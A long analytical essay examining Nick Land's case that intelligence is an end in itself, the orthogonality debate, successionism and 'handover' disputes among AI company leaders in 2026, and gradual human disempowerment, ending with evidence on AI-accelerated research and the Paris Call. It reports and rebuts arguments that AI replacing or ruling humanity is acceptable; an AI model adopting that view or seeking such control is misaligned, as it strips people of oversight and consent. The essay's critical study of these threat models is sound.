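If AI ended the dependence of economies and states on human labor, and people permanently lost control of them, Kulveit and colleagues would call that an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived in comfort. Land would welcome it, even if he agreed with them on every fact about that future.

Land has held human-centered philosophy in contempt since the 1990s, but his fullest argument that intelligence is an end in itself appeared on his blog in 2013 and 2014.

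### Land's case for intelligence

In "Against Orthogonality" and a companion post, "Stupid Monsters", Land argues roughly as follows:

1. Almost any goal requires the same means, such as staying alive, getting resources and becoming more capable.
2. Every final goal in nature began as a means and outgrew its original use.
3. There is nowhere outside nature to find other goals.
4. These means are therefore the only real ends, and the most important is becoming more intelligent.
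5. A mind becomes superintelligent by working on itself, so it will examine its goals as well as its methods.
6. A superintelligence would therefore not go on wanting paperclips.

Both sides accept the first step, which comes from Omohundro. The second step is also plausible. People like sugar because its taste led their ancestors to ripe fruit, and now they eat ice cream for pleasure. *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land, who calls this the "hypertrophy of an instrumental value".

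But the second step undermines the fourth. If a means can become an end, then music, the love of grandchildren and the pleasure of ice cream have all become ends. Nature has produced many ends, and most have little to do with becoming more intelligent. Where a goal came from doesn't determine whether somebody has it, so Land can't rule these ends out by calling only the original drives "real".

In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Malcolm Pollack attacks the third step. Pollack argues that Land can believe nobody will find a purpose outside nature, but can't know it. And if Land is right, no purpose has authority over any other, so people may choose whatever goals they like. Pollack would choose human health and happiness: "Either way, though, I'm with the monkeys." This is a good reply because Land can't use naturalism to dismiss human values and then exempt the value of intelligence from the same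 argument.

For the fifth step, Land points out that evolution failed to make people care only about spreading their genes. People use contraception, for example. Jessica Taylor notes in her review of *Xenosystems*, a collection of Land's posts, that Yudkowsky uses the same fact to show how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers want. The fact partly supports both men. An intelligent creature may well abandon the goal that shaped it, but people who use contraception don't usually use the time they save to become more intelligent.

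Taylor thinks Land has not ruled out a paperclip maximizer in theory, though she adds that researchers have found it hard to design a mind whose final goal stays separate from its means. Such a mind might be difficult to build, but that doesn't make the idea confused.

### Gandhi's pill

"Will-to-Think", which Taylor considers probably Land's best essay on the subject, takes a different approach. It uses Land's version of the Gandhi story, in which the pill offers intelligence at the risk of changed values. The argument goes:

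1. Gandhi can judge the change properly only after taking the pill.
2. To decide whether to take it, he has to think, and so he already trusts thought as his guide.
3. Refusing the pill puts something above thought, which no one can defend by thinking without contradiction.
4. Those who refuse will also lose to those who accept.
5. What anyone really wants, therefore, is more intelligence.

Land asks whether people trust anything more than intelligence "as a guide to doing 'the right thing'". The word "guide" undermines his argument, because if intelligence is a guide to the right thing, the right thing is something other than intelligence. A sailor may trust her compass above everything else to guide her home without wanting compasses for their own sake.

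Gandhi can also use thought to conclude that the pill is too risky. Suppose it would multiply the good he does by ten if his values survived, and make him useless if they didn't. If *p* is the chance that he loses his values, he should take the pill when

10 × (1 − *p*) > 1

which is true as long as *p* is below 90 percent. But a brilliant Gandhi with bad values might do ten times as much harm as the present one does good. In that case he should take it only when

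10 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* > 1

or when *p* is below 45 percent. Land would object that this judges the outcome by Gandhi's present values, but he has no others to judge it by when he makes the choice.

A reader of Taylor's review noticed that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what it would mean to keep his values. Taylor is inclined to take the pill, because she thinks people should trust the values they reach after reflection more than the ones they started with. That is reasonable if the pill changes values through reflection, as a good education does, but there is no reason to trust the new values if it changes them the way a brain injury might, even if it also improves some abilities.

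The fourth step is a forecast about who will win. It might come true, but that would not show that the losers really wanted the outcome, just as a smallpox epidemic in an unvaccinated town does not show that its residents wanted smallpox.

### Useful for everything

Money is useful for almost any purpose, which is why nearly everybody wants some. A miser who wants it for its own sake misunderstands what it is for. Intelligence is useful in much the same way, and its usefulness depends on there being other things to want. Some people do value understanding for itself, as mathematicians often do, but they usually value other things too, such as their friends and favorite meals.

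Selection doesn't necessarily favor intelligence just because it is useful, either. A young sea squirt has a simple brain that helps it find a rock to live on. Once attached, it breaks down most of that nervous system. Competition among mining robots likewise favors a planning computer only if the extra ore it helps them mine is worth the extra steel needed to build it.

Land can answer that natural selection produced everything people value, including love and music, by killing off whatever didn't work. In another post he concludes that anything spared from this process decays. But selection also produced tapeworms, and it favored kindness in humans because they lived in small groups and needed one another. Software that can copy itself in seconds may never be in that position.

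The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written a series of essays about which powers people can trust, discussed whether "power/techno-capital" is one of them in the podcast interview *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024). He argues that competition rewards whatever helps a competitor win, which may or may not include goodness. Honest traders often do better than cheats because people go back to them, so good values aren't always a handicap. But unless somebody protects good values, they survive only where they help competitors win. Slavery was profitable for centuries, and people ended it partly by force and partly by law.

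### What the winners might lack

Land's opponents start from the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky defends it by imagining an alien who will pay a million dollars for every paperclip. A clever person could work out how to make an enormous number of them, and the plan would be the same whatever the reason for wanting it. A machine could therefore make that plan because it wanted paperclips and nothing else. From there the argument continues:

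1. Intelligence is skill at finding ways to reach goals, and it can serve almost any goal.
2. The most capable minds may therefore pursue almost anything.
3. Most possible goals leave no room for the things that make life worth living.
4. A future run by such minds would probably be worthless unless somebody made sure that they had good goals.

Yudkowsky supports the third step with a 2009 thought experiment about a mind that shares every human value except a dislike of boredom. Such a mind might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

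Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible "in principle", a phrase from his wording that Taylor quotes in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. Companies don't pick an AI's goals at random, and they train their models on human writing, so going from "may" to "probably" requires evidence about how real training works.

Taylor argues that values partly depend on intelligence, a position between Bostrom's and Land's. In her review she asks how a rabbit would like the stars arranged. A rabbit has no preference because it has no idea what a star is, and if it became intelligent enough to understand the question, its wants would have to grow along with its ideas. This seems right, and it is a problem for any plan to set an AI's values permanently. But wants can grow in many ways, and a more intelligent rabbit might still care about carrots, just on a much larger scale.

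Bostrom's most disturbing picture is the "Disneyland with no children" in *Superintelligence*, a rich civilization with nobody conscious in it. The reasoning is simple:

1. Digital minds that compete fiercely and can edit themselves will remove whatever doesn't make them more productive.
2. Consciousness may be one of those things.
3. Nothing can go well or badly for a society in which nobody feels anything.
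4. Competition could therefore produce the richest civilization in history, and it would be worth nothing.

Alexander discussed this passage in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), about two weeks before "Meditations on Moloch". He thought competition would remove love, art and hobbies too, and he looked for a "very faint glimmer of hope". He imagined that the winning agents were tiny, extremely fast and perfectly predictable, so that from outside their economy would look like a new kind of physics. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, people have built patterns that copy themselves. Similar patterns might arise in the economy without any agent intending it, and they could then evolve, become conscious and study the economy around them as if it were nature. Perhaps they would eventually build an economy that swallowed them too, and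 the cycle would repeat.

Alexander warned readers that the essay descends into "total crackpottery", but it contains the serious idea that value may exist at a different level from the competition, much as a person has hobbies although their cells do not. But the conscious patterns would arise by luck, perhaps after millions of years without consciousness, so the essay gives no reason to expect competition to preserve the conscious beings who exist now.

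Most of the disagreement about Disneyland is over the second step. Consciousness evolved in animals, so it may do something useful, or it may come automatically with a certain kind of thinking. In either case, productive machines might be conscious too, but researchers have no agreed test for this. Land's argument doesn't require machines to be conscious. If intelligence is the only real end, a Disneyland with no conscious beings is a success as long as it keeps getting smarter.

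### Why should people be the measure?

Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, gave a traditional answer in November 2026 when he said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents" (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Anyone who shares Moore's faith will reject Land's claim that there are no purposes outside nature, but other people need a different reason to reject it.

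If the standard is the welfare of everything that can feel, humans have a poor record as rulers, and a kinder ruler might be an improvement. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after short and miserable lives.

Carlsmith also argues that if values are so fragile that a slight error makes the future worthless, people have reason to fear one another as well as machines. A monk and a casino owner, for example, might each hate a universe the other designed. So either values are less fragile than Yudkowsky thinks, or keeping humans in charge is not enough to protect them.

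People can object to losing control without claiming that humans are the standard by which everything should be judged. A family that would make better use of a house has no right to evict the owners who live there, and the owners don't have to prove that they are the best family. In the same way, people alive now have a claim not to be killed or ruled without their consent, even if someone else would use the planet better.

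If the successors were conscious and flourishing, part of the verdict would change, because the far future would no longer be empty like Bostrom's Disneyland without children. Some philosophers judge outcomes by the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. If a trillion AI minds, each as happy as a person, replaced ten billion people, their combined welfare would be a hundred times greater, and on this view refusing the exchange would be a terrible mistake.

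But the same sum would justify killing the inhabitants of a small country to make room for a larger, equally happy population. Almost everyone would call that a crime, because the people killed would lose everything, while their replacements would not have been wronged by never existing. Happy successors would therefore make the future after humanity much better, but they would not make it acceptable to push humanity aside. This objection would be much weaker if people chose over several generations to have fewer children and leave the world to machines they admired.

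### Successors

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. A prominent defender is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains software by reward. Sutton expects succession because he believes that no government or group decides for the whole world, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose to see their successors as offspring and be proud of them.

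All four reasons are about what will happen, and pride doesn't follow from any of them. The comparison with children supports pride better, since parents seldom see it as a loss when their children take over. But most parents hope to be alive for some of that time, and they have spent about twenty years teaching their children how to behave.

In *Handing over humanity*, an essay on what she heard after moving to San Francisco, Teslo (2026) quotes the writer Ginevra Lily Davis, who proposes that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Elon Musk became interested in AI partly to oppose the successionism of Google's cofounder Larry Page. But he now describes the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a great success for a "biological bootloader", a reference to the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

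In an October 2025 essay, Kulveit tried to explain why such ideas spread. People who build AI and believe it may kill everyone are in a painful position. An ideology in which the replacement of humanity is good, heroic or inevitable relieves that pain, so it will attract converts whether or not it is true. Kulveit's theory would explain why one employee of a large AI company could calmly tell Teslo that permanent rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other.

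Explaining why an accelerationist's belief spreads doesn't refute it, just as Chiang's theory of projection didn't refute people who fear AI. The belief that humans matter most also spreads easily among humans, for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

Wolf Tivy, an editor at Palladium, argues that one can accept Land's forecast without sharing his attitude. Land once called him a "monkey socialist" for saying that the system should keep serving human purposes, and Tivy now thinks Land was mostly right that it can't. But Land also holds that progress comes from competition, and Tivy observes that competitors succeed by looking after themselves, so someone who gives up having a family to serve the growth of intelligence in general is a loser by Land's own standard. If the outcome is inevitable, Tivy adds, "maybe it's not your problem". He advises people to become more capable in their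 own lives and, if machines are going to replace them, to put up a fight worth remembering.

Tivy's argument is the best reply so far to Land's enthusiasm, because it shows that someone can accept all of Land's forecast without having any duty to the machines. It is much less useful against gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues think people lose control because each company and person does what makes sense in their own situation, which is roughly what Tivy recommends.

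### The dispute over handing over

A larger group wants humanity to survive but would let AI run the world. Teslo calls this view handoverism. In a recent essay she quotes, Alexander writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it fully shared their values, he would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". He had hoped for something similar in 2014. He sees little point in people supervising a machine that understands what they want better than they do.

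Teslo asks how anybody could be sure of such a machine, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. One loss would remain however benevolent the machine was. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes a friend who had Claude optimize a computer-assisted speedrun of the game *Pokémon Blue*. The friend, who had never run the game before, had a new world record within a couple of days. The record was real but lacked much of what people admire in a record, and a civilization could be full of such achievements.

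By late November 2026, the heads of the AI companies were arguing publicly about handing authority to AI. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument starts with the roughly 40,000 Americans who die on the roads each year. If self-driving cars prevented 80 percent of those deaths, insisting on human drivers would mean 32,000 avoidable deaths a year and would be hard to defend. The same reasoning applies to medicine, and perhaps eventually to government.

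Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea terrible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to Mills's report the day it appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused his rivals of using phrases like "human control" as slogans while building the same products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

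Amodei's distinction is a good one, because a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go. But in a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people, which would amount to governing. He offered this only as one possibility and suggested that the rules might come from human values. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that such writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders count for more than Amodei's denial.

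Delegating enough tasks can also amount to delegating government. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Voters might still choose the government's goals, but they wouldn't understand their options.

| Future | Is anyone conscious? | Are people alive? | Do people decide? | Who would accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
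| Unconscious machines | No | No | No | Land, if intelligence kept growing |
| Conscious AI successors | Yes | No | No | Successionists |
| A benevolent AI ruler | Yes | Yes | No | Alexander, if he were sure of its values |
| AI that works under human government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Amodei, Altman and Wang, by their public statements |

None of the executives defended any of the outcomes in the first three rows, but Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks many people in the industry expect one of them. He told an audience at Harvard in October that this "silent consensus" comes from a shared intuition that the outcome is inevitable, not from agreement that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover,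 but the figure is a rough guess because Teslo had been in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay.

According to Mills, Amodei has also said that people will often "want to stay in charge" even where machines would decide better. This is the clearest statement in the dispute that control has value apart from its results. Most people already believe this about their own lives. An adult would still want to choose her own job and partner even if her parents could choose better ones for her.

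People who don't share that belief still have a reason to be careful. A society can hand over control later, once it knows more about the machines, but it may never get control back. While it waits, though, people will die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. Waiting also works only if people can stay in charge of something much more intelligent than they are, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he dislikes handover as much as its other critics do, but the only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence at all.

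## Whether the process can be steered

Mowshowitz would prefer not to build superintelligence, but people have that option only while they can decide together what to build and enforce the decision. In his 2017 introduction to accelerationism, Land argued that they are losing this ability.

### A shrinking window

Land argues that technology keeps shortening the time available for a decision, though people treat that time as fixed because so far they have always had some. In his view, institutions that can't keep up get worse at deciding anything. He writes that if a public debate about acceleration is now beginning, it is "just in time to be too late".

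His argument comes down to a comparison. A decision can steer a process only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to carry it out < time until the decision stops mattering

Land claims that institutions are taking longer to act while the time left to act gets shorter. In his account, the accelerationist answers "You're finally saying that now?" when people at last see the danger and say that somebody must do something.

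The European Union's AI Act fits this description well. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, a kind of system the draft had hardly considered, and lawmakers had to write new rules for it. The Commission gained the power to fine the makers of such models only in August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

But people can also decide in advance. After the 1987 crash, American stock exchanges adopted rules that halt trading when prices fall too far. Under the current version, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes. Computers trade too fast for an official to step in, but the rule halted trading four times in March 2020, and each halt gave people 15 minutes to think. Land doesn't consider that one decision can give people time to make the next.

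He could reply that such rules cover only dangers someone has foreseen. The exchanges learned from a crash they survived, but if people lost their influence permanently, they couldn't write the rule afterward.

### Will, can and should

Land treats three claims as one: that the process will happen, that nobody can stop it, and that nobody should try. If a fishing town's boats catch cod faster than the cod can breed, a biologist may correctly predict that the cod will disappear. No skipper can stop this alone, because the others would catch whatever she left, but the whole town could stop it by agreeing on a quota.

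Land's point that owners must maximize profit or lose ground applies only to owners acting alone. His argument that the time to act is shrinking is the only one that applies to society as a whole. To show that the process can't be steered, it would have to establish that every possible agreement would come too late, not just that society has wasted years.

Even a small chance of steering the process can make an attempt worthwhile if enough is at stake. If failure were certain, trying would be pointless but not wrong. To show that nobody should try, Land needs his separate argument that intelligence matters more than people. In the 2017 essay he merely asserts that the point of analyzing capitalism is "to do more of it".

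### Four kinds of measure

Like the left-wing accelerationists who hoped to redirect technology, Kulveit and colleagues think people can still change the outcome. They write that it is "currently possible to intervene" and propose four groups of measures, three of which would each change a different part of Land's comparison.

Measuring human influence would help people notice its loss sooner. Researchers could track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much popular culture people still create, how complicated laws have become and how far AI takes part in lobbying. But it is hard to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that replaces them. For example, a count of judges who use AI would include both those who use it to find precedents, which may improve their decisions, and those who sign whatever it drafts and no longer decide cases themselves.

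Governments could delay gradual disempowerment by limiting AI's influence. They could require that humans make critical decisions, restrict AI systems from owning assets, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because the more a limit costs, the more reason people have to get around it. Suppose a bank must have an employee review each of its two million loan applications a year, at $20 each. The rule would cost the bank $40 million a year. It could save most of that by giving reviewers only a few seconds per application, but then the software would effectively be making the decisions.

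Limits also need to apply in many countries. If only some governments gave up AI profits to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies might end up being those where citizens had the least influence.

Proposals to strengthen human influence would help people decide faster and better. They include quicker and more representative democratic procedures, and markets in which traders bet on what a policy would do if adopted. People might also have AI delegates to argue for their interests at machine speed. Delegates are risky because someone whose delegate negotiates a thousand agreements an hour can check only a few of them, and would depend on the delegate much as a busy minister depends on AI briefings. Kulveit and colleagues also want AI systems to produce work that people can understand, which would make the agreements easier to check but might slow the delegate down.

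The remaining group, aligning whole systems, would make emergency decisions less necessary. Institutions would keep serving people even when they no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "ecosystem alignment", and it is more a field of research they would like to see than a measure anyone could adopt. They say they lack a "compelling positive vision" of a society that uses very capable AI and keeps people in charge, and that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

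That admission is serious, because the limits on AI are meant to hold until somebody finds a lasting solution. But a problem can be solvable before anyone has a plan. Chemists first warned in 1974 that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut those gases. Industry could develop affordable substitutes for them, though, whereas the substitute for AI would be human work, which companies are trying to avoid paying for.

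### Cooperating out of a trap

Alexander put his hope in a benevolent superintelligence that would permanently end destructive competition. Artir, who writes the blog Nintil, replied that people can escape many of these competitive traps themselves because they care at least a little about one another.

Alexander imagined a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anybody who objects. They all hate the rule but obey it because they fear each other. Artir points out that these people have families. Somebody says at dinner that the system is absurd, and her relatives, who agree, don't kill her. They tell trusted friends, and the agreement spreads until nobody enforces the rule.

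That works partly because nobody profits from the shocks. The fish farmers in Alexander's other example do profit from polluting, and a little concern for the neighbors wouldn't persuade them to run $300 filters. Artir proposes a contract for them in which each owner promises to run a filter. The promise binds only if all 1,000 owners sign, and a court fines anyone who breaks it. Switching off a filter gains its owner $299 a month, so any larger monthly fine makes switching it off unprofitable.

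The requirement that everybody sign is a weakness. If each owner independently has a 99.9 percent chance of signing, the chance that all of them do is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

Artir anticipates that an owner might demand payment for signing, and would let a court decide whether that owner had any right to pollute. The owners could also make the contract binding once 990 of them sign. Those 990 would each earn $1,000 − $10 − $300 = $690, nearly as much as the $700 they would earn if everyone joined.

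A defender of Alexander would answer that the farmers are subject to a court, while countries competing to build AI are not. Artir's best counterevidence is that countries have sometimes backed away from an arms race without a world government. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. Still, the reduction took decades, and the remaining warheads could destroy most large cities.

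Artir concedes that he hasn't solved the problem of competition among digital minds that can copy themselves, or that of a superintelligence with bad goals. These problems worried Alexander most, and companies can already copy AI agents in seconds. Artir claims only that people have the tools to cooperate, with "no guarantee that we will be wise enough to use them".

### Backlash

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He argues that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse and omit the negative feedback that might correct it. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues treat people almost as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike partly over AI in 2023. AI now threatens many highly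 skilled workers, who may be better at organizing than the Luddites were.

Jedlička also thinks that expecting superintelligence could cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before superintelligence exists. If people believed that machines were about to take over, they might rise up and stop the research. The prediction would then defeat itself, which is the reverse of the CCRU's hyperstition. Land's essays might frighten voters into banning the project as well as attract engineers to it.

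The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss strikes, regulation and revolt. They argue that AI weakens all three, for example by letting the police predict and prevent protests. They could add that people in the milder version of their scenario get richer every year and so have little reason to revolt.

They could also cite the writers' strike as support for their theory. It lasted 148 days and won limits on how studios use AI, but it worked because the studios still needed writers. If software could have written the scripts, the studios could have waited as long as they liked.

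This answer leaves open when a backlash would come. Soldiers and police officers are still human, and most governments still depend on taxes from people's pay. States would therefore still need their citizens if a backlash came in the next few years, but might not if it came thirty years later. Jedlička admits that even an early revolt could fail, and that a government that suppressed it might entrench the existing order for decades.

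Land would attribute all such resistance to the Human Security System and expect it to fail. But he doesn't say when it would fail or what would count as success, so no amount of successful resistance could prove him wrong.

### Recent evidence

Some people are already resisting AI. Jedlička lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI models by poisoning their training data, and union campaigns for rules on AI at work. These efforts support his claim that people won't stay passive, but he admits that they are so far too small to halt the spread of AI. It is also unclear from these efforts what most people would give up to slow that spread, or whether most people worry about losing political influence as well as their jobs. Like the drivers who would each save $2 from a new law, most people may individually care too little to outweigh a few companies that care a great deal.

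The American government can act fast, so Land's statement that "Doing anything, at this point, would take too long" is false as a general claim. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department announced limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, and parts of the rule took effect the same day. Nvidia then designed chips for China that stayed just within the limits, and in October 2023 the department tightened the rule to cover those too.

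But officials can block a sale without the public being able to steer the process. The department wanted to hold back China's military, not to keep people in charge of AI. American companies could still buy the same chips and use AI to speed up their own research.

That research provides the best evidence for Land's view. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further speed-up. This looks like the long-range runaway of "Circuitries", in which a system redesigns itself as it grows.

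The size of the effect is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. A law that took five years to pass would therefore have to cope with 5.5 to 14.5 years of progress at the old pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate.

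Research can double in speed without people losing influence twice as fast. A hospital may take years to let software read X-rays, however quickly the software improves, and doctors and patients can use those years to decide whether they want that.

The investigation does show that noticing can take months. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the document, Anthropic called it "plausible" that it had already exceeded that figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. The public learned this in November, almost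 four months later, and only because Anthropic had given METR access.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes, "We are running out of time." Land could have written the same, but Mowshowitz adds, "We could stop the labs." A handful of companies with known addresses would be easier to stop than the worldwide market that Land described. But the companies find it hard to stop themselves. Brinsa reports that in September Amodei called on the industry to slow down while his own company's research was speeding up. His company would lose ground if it slowed down alone.

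The Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety from November 9, is the nearest thing to a quota so far. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as its first signatories. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including Japan and the United Kingdom. The developers that signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use.

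Rivals can evidently agree on something, and support can grow quickly. In September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France didn't sign that appeal, but it hosted the Paris meeting seven weeks later. However, the Paris Call lacks the fines and court enforcement that make Artir's contract work. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the talks.

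The signatories were also trying to prevent different problems, namely people misusing AI and AI systems escaping control. They hope for "widespread adoption" of systems that pass their tests. Kulveit and colleagues fear what widespread adoption would do even if every system obeyed its owner. A government could keep every promise in the declaration and have a working off switch for every model, yet be unable to use the switches because the country's hospitals, banks and tax offices could no longer run without the models.
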